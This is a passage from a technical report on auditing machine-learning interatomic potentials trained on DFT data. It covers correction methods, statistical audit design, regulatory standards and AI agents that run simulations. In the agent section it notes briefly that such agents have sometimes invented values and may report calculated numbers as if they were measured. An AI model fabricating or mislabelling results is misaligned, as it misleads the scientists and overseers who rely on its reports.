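Uncorrected PBE does better than this for reactions that involve only compounds, with an average error of about 35 meV per atom. A correction could therefore improve formation energies on average and still make stability predictions worse.

Reents and colleagues tested whether the errors in the corrections are independent by shuffling the corrections among the compounds, which removes any similarity between the corrections for related compounds. Up to 45% of the compounds then changed between stable and unstable. With the real corrections, the share was just over 15% at the strictest threshold, and below 10% when they penalised large or abrupt corrections more heavily. So the errors in the real corrections are far from independent. However, the test doesn't measure how many of the changes were right.

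Huang and colleagues could check this against r2SCAN, because they trained a network on the differences between PBE and r2SCAN energies in MatPES. The network reduced the average difference from 107 to 14.3 meV per atom. In six two-element systems, eight phases were stable with only one of the two functionals, and the corrected energies gave the same stability result as r2SCAN for six of them. Fe2O3, for example, is 17 meV per atom above the PBE hull but on the hull with both r2SCAN and the corrected energies. The correction also introduced new errors, such as putting MoCl4 on the hull when r2SCAN places it 116 meV per atom above.

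The corrected energies also improved predicted battery voltages. For LiCoO2, PBE gives voltages that are much too low, and the correction brought them close to the r2SCAN and experimental values. For a lithium manganese oxide, the correction improved the voltages but added a step to the voltage curve that r2SCAN doesn't predict and missed one that r2SCAN does.

Correcting formation enthalpies by delta-learning needs about a thousand measurements, and the correction takes almost no time to compute. Simak, Delczeg-Czirjak and Eriksson (2025), in *Machine learning for improved density functional theory thermodynamics*, trained a small network this way for alloys. But the correction applies only to the property it was trained on. It doesn't change the forces, so it wouldn't change a simulation of melting.

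### Fitting a potential to measured averages

To correct a simulation, modellers have to change the potential itself, but measurements don't provide a label for each arrangement of atoms. A measured density, for example, corresponds to an average over a long simulation, and rerunning the simulation after every small change to the network would take far too long.

Differentiable trajectory reweighting avoids most of this work. The modeller runs one simulation, saves snapshots, and estimates what a slightly different potential would have given by changing how much each snapshot counts:

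weight of a snapshot ∝ exp(−(U_new − U_old) / kT)

U_old and U_new are the energies of the whole block of atoms in that snapshot under the old and new potentials. The weighted average is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so ordinary training methods can adjust the parameters until the average matches the measurement.

Suppose half the snapshots have a density of 0.90 g/cm³ and half have 1.10, so the average is 1.00, but the measured value is 0.98. The denser snapshots should make up 40% of the total weight instead of 50%. That requires raising their energy relative to the others by kT × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 10 meV for the whole block at room temperature. A small change in energy can therefore correct an average. If the change becomes too large, a few snapshots carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable, so the program runs a new simulation.

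*Refining Machine Learning Potentials through Thermodynamic Theory of Phase Transitions* (Fuchs and Zavadlav, 2025) applies this method to titanium, which changes crystal structure at 1,155 K and melts at 1,941 K. The initial potential matched its DFT labels to 3.9 meV per atom but put the structural transition 100 to 150 K too low and the melting point about 200 K too low. Fuchs and Zavadlav therefore trained the potential to give the two phases in each transition equal free energies at the measured temperature, and penalised changes in pressure to keep the volumes about the same.

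The retrained potential predicted both transitions to within 50 K of experiment at pressures up to 5 GPa. Its average energy error against DFT rose from 3.9 to 21.7 meV per atom. The correction requires a change of roughly this size, because the melting-point formula implies that raising titanium's melting point by 200 K means shifting the energy difference between solid and liquid by about 15 meV per atom. The retrained potential would therefore rank worse on a benchmark based on DFT labels, although it describes the phase transitions of real titanium better.

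Training targeted the transitions, so the other properties are a better test. The arrangement of atoms in the liquid hardly changed, and the predicted diffusion rate moved closer to the measured one. But the volumes of all the phases remained too small, and the dimensions of the low-temperature crystal changed even though nothing in the training data required it.

Other groups have adapted the method. *Hybrid ab initio and empirical machine learning models* (2025) adds a term for the measured value to the usual loss, so the potential must still match DFT while it learns from experiment. *Universal Thermodynamic Interatomic Potentials for Crystalline Materials* (2026) applies reweighting to alloys, fitting a model to the measured compositions at which one phase separates into two.

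### Correcting a potential from outside

Retraining requires access to a network's parameters, which may not be available for commercial potentials. In *A thermodynamic correction layer for machine learning interatomic potentials*, Menon, Sánchez Ortega and Drautz (2026) instead leave the original potential unchanged and add a second, much simpler one to it. In October 2026, they tested this for 11 metals on GRACE, a general-purpose potential trained on PBE data.

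They first simulate both phases with GRACE to find the predicted transition temperature and the entropy change. The melting-point formula, used in reverse, then gives the energy shift needed between the two phases:

shift = entropy change × (reference temperature − predicted temperature)

For gold, the entropy change is 0.097 meV per kelvin for each atom and the temperature is 493 K too low, so the shift is about 48 meV per atom. Next, they fit the second potential so that its average energy differs by this amount between the solid and the liquid. The formula is approximate, so they measure the transition temperature again and repeat the process if necessary. No metal needed more than three rounds. These are some of the results:

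| Transition | Reference | GRACE | GRACE with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, melting | 1,337 K | 844 K | 1,346 K |
| Silver, melting | 1,235 K | 985 K | 1,232 K |
| Titanium, melting | 1,941 K | 1,785 K | 1,942 K |
| Titanium, between crystal structures | 1,155 K | 1,273 K | 1,147 K |
| Zirconium, between crystal structures | 1,139 K | 1,126 K | 1,100 K |

For titanium, the whole procedure took about 55 hours on a high-end graphics processor, mostly for the free-energy calculations. That is much less computation than relabelling a dataset takes, but each element needs its own correction, and its transition temperatures must already have been measured.

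### Right for the wrong reason

A neural network potential has far more parameters than there are measured transition temperatures, so many different changes to it would give the right melting point. Some of those changes could make its predictions of other properties worse. O'Hagan's friction example has the same problem.

For example, GRACE wrongly predicts that vanadium's ordinary crystal structure would collapse under certain small deformations at absolute zero. The corrected potential gives a melting point of 2,186 K, only 3 K from the reference value. It still predicts that the crystal is unstable, so checking the melting point alone would not reveal the fault.

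A correction to the atoms' energy also can't supply physics that the potential lacks. If magnetism affects which phase of a metal is stable and the potential doesn't include magnetism, the correction can reproduce the measured transition temperature only by changing something else. The prediction could then be wrong again under conditions that affect the magnetism.

Modellers can limit the damage by keeping the correction small and checking properties they did not fit. In Menon and colleagues' checks, stiffness under compression and the structure of the liquids hardly changed. The energy needed to remove an atom from the crystal moved closer to experiment for gold, silver, copper, nickel and molybdenum, where GRACE's values had been too low. For aluminium and vanadium, GRACE's values were already too high, and the correction raised them slightly further.

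High pressure was a harder test of the corrections. With a correction fitted only at zero pressure, copper's predicted melting point stayed within 15 K of one measured curve up to 4 GPa and was 35 K above it at 6 GPa. Older measurements lie up to 60 K above the same curve, so it is unclear whether the remaining difference is an error. The zero-pressure correction for titanium failed to reproduce the measured boundary between crystal structures at higher pressures. Adding the high-pressure data to the fit solved this, but those data could then no longer be used to test the correction.

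That trade-off applies to every measurement used in training. Menon and colleagues call their corrected temperatures "calibrated quantities rather than independent predictions". PFP v8 gives less accurate melting points than the corrected GRACE, but its training data included no measured melting points. Its error of 133 K is therefore a better guide to the error to expect for a material whose melting point nobody has measured.

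## How should someone audit a simulator-trained model?

An overseer is anyone who must decide whether to rely on a model's output, such as a laboratory head, reviewer, funder or regulator. Overseers can rarely check more than a few of a model's predictions by measurement, so the procedure below starts with the steps that take the least work and uses their results to decide what to measure. The cost estimates are rough.

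| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish what produced the labels | Mixed or mismatched energy scales | Undocumented choices | Hours of reading |
| 2. List the simulator's known errors | Biases that others have measured in similar compounds | Errors in unfamiliar chemistry | A day or two of reading |
| 3. Rerun the simulator on a sample | Fit error | All inherited error | Hours of computing per compound |
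| 4. Compare with a second simulator | Predictions that depend on the functional | Errors that both simulators share | About four times step 3, for r2SCAN |
| 5. Measure a sample | The total error, whatever its cause | Rare failures, and compounds that nobody can make | Days or weeks of laboratory work per compound |
| 6. Check the error bars against the measurements | Error bars that are much too narrow | Slightly narrow error bars | Almost nothing after step 5 |
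| 7. Rely on, correct, restrict or reject the model | – | – | A wrong decision can waste months |

Engineers call step 3 verification and steps 5 and 6 validation. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) treats the usual test on held-out data as verification. Validation requires independent observations not used to train or calibrate the model.

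### What produced the labels, and what is wrong with them?

For step 1, the overseer needs to know the functional, the numerical settings, any use of a Hubbard U, and whether the developers pooled data from several sources. Jakeman and colleagues recommend that developers document the biases of every data source and how they handled failed or abnormal calculations.

Fitted corrections need particular care, because developers can apply them to the labels before training or to the predictions afterwards. The Materials Project's correction for VO2 is about −1 eV per atom. If someone compared an uncorrected prediction with a corrected hull, VO2 would look about 1 eV per atom less stable than it should. Running the model on a few well-known stable compounds first would expose a mistake this large.

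The developer of a commercial model may not disclose the functional used to generate its training data. The overseer can often infer it by comparing the model's predictions with public PBE and r2SCAN energies for a few dozen structures. The two functionals differ by about 107 meV per atom on average, much more than a good model's fit error.

Step 2 is to write down the expected direction and size of the error for each property and family of compounds before measuring anything. This makes it harder to explain away an awkward result later. The auditor should also note where nobody has measured the error, because those families are good candidates for new measurements.

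### Recalculating some of the predictions

In step 3, the new calculations must use the same functional and settings that produced the labels. Otherwise, as with the DFT densities of the ten minerals, it is hard to tell fit error from simulator error. It helps to recalculate one random sample from all the candidates and another from the shortlist, since a search tends to select compounds whose fit errors make them look better than they are. If the errors follow a bell curve, 50 compounds are enough to estimate their root-mean-square size to within about 10%.

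Some predictions, such as melting points, come from simulations that are too long to repeat with DFT. The overseer can instead recalculate the energies of snapshots from the simulation, as Menon and colleagues did for gold and copper.

Step 4 is most useful near a decision threshold. Ranking GNoME's entries by composition and distance from the hull found 46% of the disagreements between PBE and r2SCAN with 20% of the recalculations. A disagreement is a reason to measure the compound, because r2SCAN, the newer functional, isn't always right. For properties that need long simulations, a calibrated ensemble like PET-UAFD can serve the same purpose.

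### How many measurements are enough?

Suppose the overseer wants to detect an average error of 50 meV per atom, and the errors of individual compounds scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 100. The average of n measured errors then has a standard error of 100/√n. In the usual test at 5% significance, the overseer concludes that there is a bias if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of passing that mark, the true bias has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

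50 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 100/√n

n = (2.80 × 100/50)² ≈ 31.4

So the audit needs about 32 measurements, or 34 if the overseer has to estimate the scatter from the same data. Detecting a bias of 25 meV would take four times as many.

A scatter of 100 meV per atom is realistic. *ORCHID* (2026) compares DFT databases with formation enthalpies that software extracted from research papers. The Materials Project's values differed from the measured ones by 9.6 kJ per mole of atoms on average, or about 99 meV per atom. But a few errors were very large, so the root-mean-square error was 1.6 times a robust estimate of the spread (one that gives outliers little weight). If the overseer planned with a robust estimate of 100 meV per atom and the real standard deviation was 160, the audit would need 81 measurements instead of 32.

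Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. In *ORCHID*, the average difference was about 93 meV per atom for calorimetry, which measures heat directly, and 127 for methods based on cell voltages or vapour pressures. The methods may have covered different compounds, but using one method throughout an audit is still safer. Some of the extracted values are also printed with the opposite sign to DFT's, so the overseer should check a very large discrepancy in the original paper before blaming the model.

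An average error over all chemistries can hide biases in individual families. Suppose half of the candidates are oxides whose predicted energies are 60 meV per atom too low, and half are intermetallics whose predicted energies are 60 meV per atom too high. The average error is zero, so testing it would not reveal these biases, however many measurements were made. If the errors within each family have a scatter of 100 meV per atom, testing the families separately with 22 measurements each gives an 80% chance of detecting each bias.

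Separate tests also produce more false alarms. With five unbiased families, there is a 23% chance that at least one appears biased at the 5% level. Testing each family at the 1% level lowers this to about 5%, but detecting a bias of 50 meV then takes 47 measurements per family.

### Why testing only the best candidates is misleading

Measuring errors only on the top-ranked candidates mixes the model's bias with the effect of selection. In the earlier search example, the selected candidates' errors averaged −55 meV per atom, even though the model had no bias over the whole set. An auditor who tested only those candidates might add 55 meV per atom to every prediction and make most of them worse.

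A random sample of the shortlist shows how far to trust it, but to measure the model's own bias, the overseer needs compounds that the model had no part in choosing. Rejected candidates would be ideal, but many are probably impossible to make. Known compounds with published measurements are a practical substitute. If they were in the training data, their fit errors may be unusually small. But because the labels came from DFT, their inherited errors will still show unless the model has corrections fitted to the same measurements.

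The auditor should also record every compound that the laboratory fails to make. Some attempts fail because the reaction is too slow and others because the prediction was wrong, so leaving out the failures probably makes the model look better than it is.

A targeted sample covers families where steps 2 to 4 suggest a problem. Its results should be weighted before they go into the overall average, because the sample overrepresents suspicious cases. If the laboratory measures half of the suspicious compounds and a tenth of the others, each suspicious compound measured should count twice and each of the others ten times.

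### Checking the error bars and deciding

In step 6, the overseer widens the model's intervals to account for measurement error, then counts how many measured values fall inside them. If the model's standard deviation is 20 meV per atom and the measurement's is 25, the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 25²), or about 32, and the 95% interval is ±63. Using ±39, from the model alone, would count experimental noise as model error.

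If the 95% intervals are correct, five or more of 32 measurements would fall outside them only about 2% of the time. If the intervals actually covered 80% of cases, this would happen about 80% of the time. If they covered 90%, it would happen only 21% of the time, so 32 measurements are too few to reliably detect intervals that are slightly too narrow.

In step 7, the overseer can reasonably rely on the model if its total error is small compared with the differences that matter for the decision. A correction makes sense if the bias is similar throughout a family and there are enough measurements to hold some back for testing the correction. If the errors are large only in certain families, the overseer can restrict the model to the others. The overseer should reject a model that ranks the measured compounds no better than a simple chemical rule does.

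The decision also depends on the consequences of an error. If researchers use the model only to choose which compound to make next, a wrong prediction may waste a week. The same error would matter far more if they relied on the model to claim that a battery material won't decompose in use.

### An invented screening project

The numbers in this example are invented. A catalyst manufacturer uses a public potential to screen 6,000 oxides of 3d metals and 6,000 intermetallics. The potential predicts that about 1,300 of the oxides and 800 of the intermetallics are on or below the hull. An ensemble gives 95% error bars of ±39 meV per atom.

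The company's chemist spends two days on steps 1 and 2. She finds that the labels are PBE energies, with a Hubbard U for the oxides but not for the metals, so she rules out using the model to study how oxygen binds to metal surfaces. She makes sure the candidates and their competitors have the same corrections. r2SCAN gave GNoME's oxides of this kind higher decomposition energies than PBE did, so she expects the potential to overestimate the oxides' stability.

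For step 3, she runs PBE on 100 random candidates. The potential's fit errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 meV per atom. On 100 shortlisted compounds, its energies are about 7 meV per atom too low on average, because selecting for low predicted energy favors compounds whose energies the potential underestimates.

For step 4, she recalculates a fifth of the shortlist with r2SCAN, prioritizing compounds near the hull. The recalculation moves 30% of the oxides in this sample above the hull, but only 8% of the intermetallics.

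In step 5, the laboratory tries to make 30 oxides and 30 intermetallics, drawn at random from the shortlist. For each one it makes, it measures the energy of forming the compound from its competitors. At a week each, this is more than a year's work for one person. Six of the oxides don't form. The chemist also collects published measurements for 40 known compounds in each family. In the table, errors are prediction minus measurement in meV per atom, and each average has a standard error of 7 to 9:

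| | Oxides | Intermetallics |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, shortlisted compounds | −54 | −29 |
| Average error, known compounds | −30 | +2 |
| Measured values inside the 95% intervals (step 6) | 14 of 24 | 23 of 30 |

The known compounds suggest that the potential is biased only for the oxides, by about −30, and that selection accounts for most of the remaining error. From the shortlist alone, the potential would seem biased for both families. The true figure for shortlisted oxides may be worse than −54, because the six that didn't form may have been among the least stable. The error bars are too narrow for both families.

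In step 7, the company adds 30 meV per atom to every oxide prediction and makes the cutoff stricter to allow for selection. In this example, the true energies have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 80, and the errors have a standard deviation of 40. A compound with a corrected prediction of zero has an expected true energy of +20, and the expected energy reaches zero only at a corrected prediction of −25.

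The new cutoff of −25 leaves about 490 compounds in each family. The company measures ten more oxides to test the correction before relying on it, and it stops quoting the ensemble's error bars as if they included the difference between predictions and experiment.

### When AI agents run the simulations

AI agents now do much of this work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a system of agents that runs complex simulations from start to finish. A person may see only the final report, so the report has to show where each number came from.

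An agent passes on the errors of the simulator or database it uses. *AGAPI-Agents* (2025) compares the values an agent reported with the DFT values it had retrieved and with experiment. It attributes much of the error in band gaps to "functional-choice error inherited by the agent". Taking the values from the HSE06 functional instead of OptB88vdW reduced the error about fivefold without any change to the agent. In another case, the database lists a superconducting transition temperature of 32.7 K for MgB2, but the measured value is about 39 K, so an agent that copied the database perfectly would still be off by about 6 K.

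Tests of such agents can be circular in the same way as tests of potentials. *AutoDFT* (2026) presents agents that set up and run DFT calculations, and compares their results for 20 materials with the Materials Project's PBE values. This is a sensible test of whether the agents run DFT properly, but an agent that reported PBE's false band gap of zero for germanium would do well on a test like this.

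A useful report from an agent would state:

- whether each number comes from a measurement, a simulator or a model trained on a simulator
- the functional, corrections and settings, and the name and version of any model
- which competing compounds the hull includes, and at what temperature the result applies
- how many candidates the agent considered and how it chose among them
- the typical error against experiment for similar compounds, or that nobody has measured it
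- where to find the input and output files, since agents have sometimes invented values

For example, "A3X is stable" would become: "A PBE-trained potential places A3X 20 meV per atom below the Materials Project hull, and a direct PBE calculation places it 12 meV per atom below. A3X was the best of 12,000 candidates, and nobody has made it."

Results also depend on the version of the language model. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 language models on four materials tasks and found that GPT models' performance varied by 9–43% over 18 months.

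No published study seems to have measured how often language models confuse calculated values with measured ones, though they probably do sometimes. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* includes the example prompt "predict the bandgap of BaTiO3", which doesn't specify whether the user wants a calculated or a measured value. For silicon, the bandgap calculated with PBE is little more than half the measured one, and both could have been in a model's training data. A simple test would be to ask a model for 50 properties whose PBE and measured values differ widely, then check which values it gives and how it labels them.

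Mixing measured values with values taken from models can make a simulator look more accurate than it is. When *ORCHID* added the modeled values in its source papers to the measured ones, the Materials Project's average error fell from 9.6 to 8.5 kJ per mole of atoms. Part of that drop may come from the different compounds in the enlarged set.

Users may not ask where a number came from. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that academic scientists who use ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests. The scientists may have checked other answers elsewhere, but it is safer for the agent to state each number's source without being asked.

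### What official standards require

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) addresses inherited error most directly. NASA wrote the first version in response to a review that followed the Columbia space shuttle accident. The standard defines validation as comparing a model with the real world for an intended use, and grades the evidence from 0 to 4. Level 2 requires good agreement with measurements on a similar system, and level 4 requires agreement with the real system across its full operating range.

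A developer may test a fast copy of a simulator against the simulator itself, but the copy's validation level then cannot exceed the simulator's. For example, a potential tested only against PBE cannot have a higher validation level than PBE.

NASA also requires an estimate of the uncertainty in reports to decision makers, or a clear statement that none is available. If someone uses a model outside the conditions in which it was validated, the results must carry a warning that explains which limit was exceeded, by how much and with what likely consequences. NASA doesn't set a minimum level of evidence, so each project has to choose its own.

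The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance for simulators and for AI. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a risk-based assessment of physics-based models. It excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*.

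In January 2025, the FDA proposed a seven-step assessment for AI models that support decisions about drugs. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* explains that companies would have to show that a model's output is credible for one specific use, through an assessment based on risk. pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* notes that the proposal doesn't cover drug discovery, so a network that imitates a simulator in early research could fall outside it. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) still described the proposal as a nonbinding draft.

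The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a group working on the validation of machine learning. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists this group separately from those for particular kinds of simulation. None of these documents is specific to searches for new materials, so laboratories, journals and funders mostly have to set their own rules.

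### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Audits compete for laboratory time with a growing number of ideas to test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, of whom 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

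The surveyed scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. They also worked in many fields and reported their own impressions, so the survey doesn't show how much of the backlog comes from simulator-trained models.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the top-scoring materials from AlphaEvolve, one of its agents, as leads that someone still has to make and measure. It calls for more public investment in experimental facilities and automated laboratories.

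The number of measurements an audit needs hardly depends on the length of the list. If the scatter in the errors is the same, measuring 32 randomly chosen compounds can reveal an average bias of 50 meV per atom about as well among 100,000 candidates as among 1,000. A longer list needs more measurements only if it includes more families of compounds that the overseer wants to test separately.
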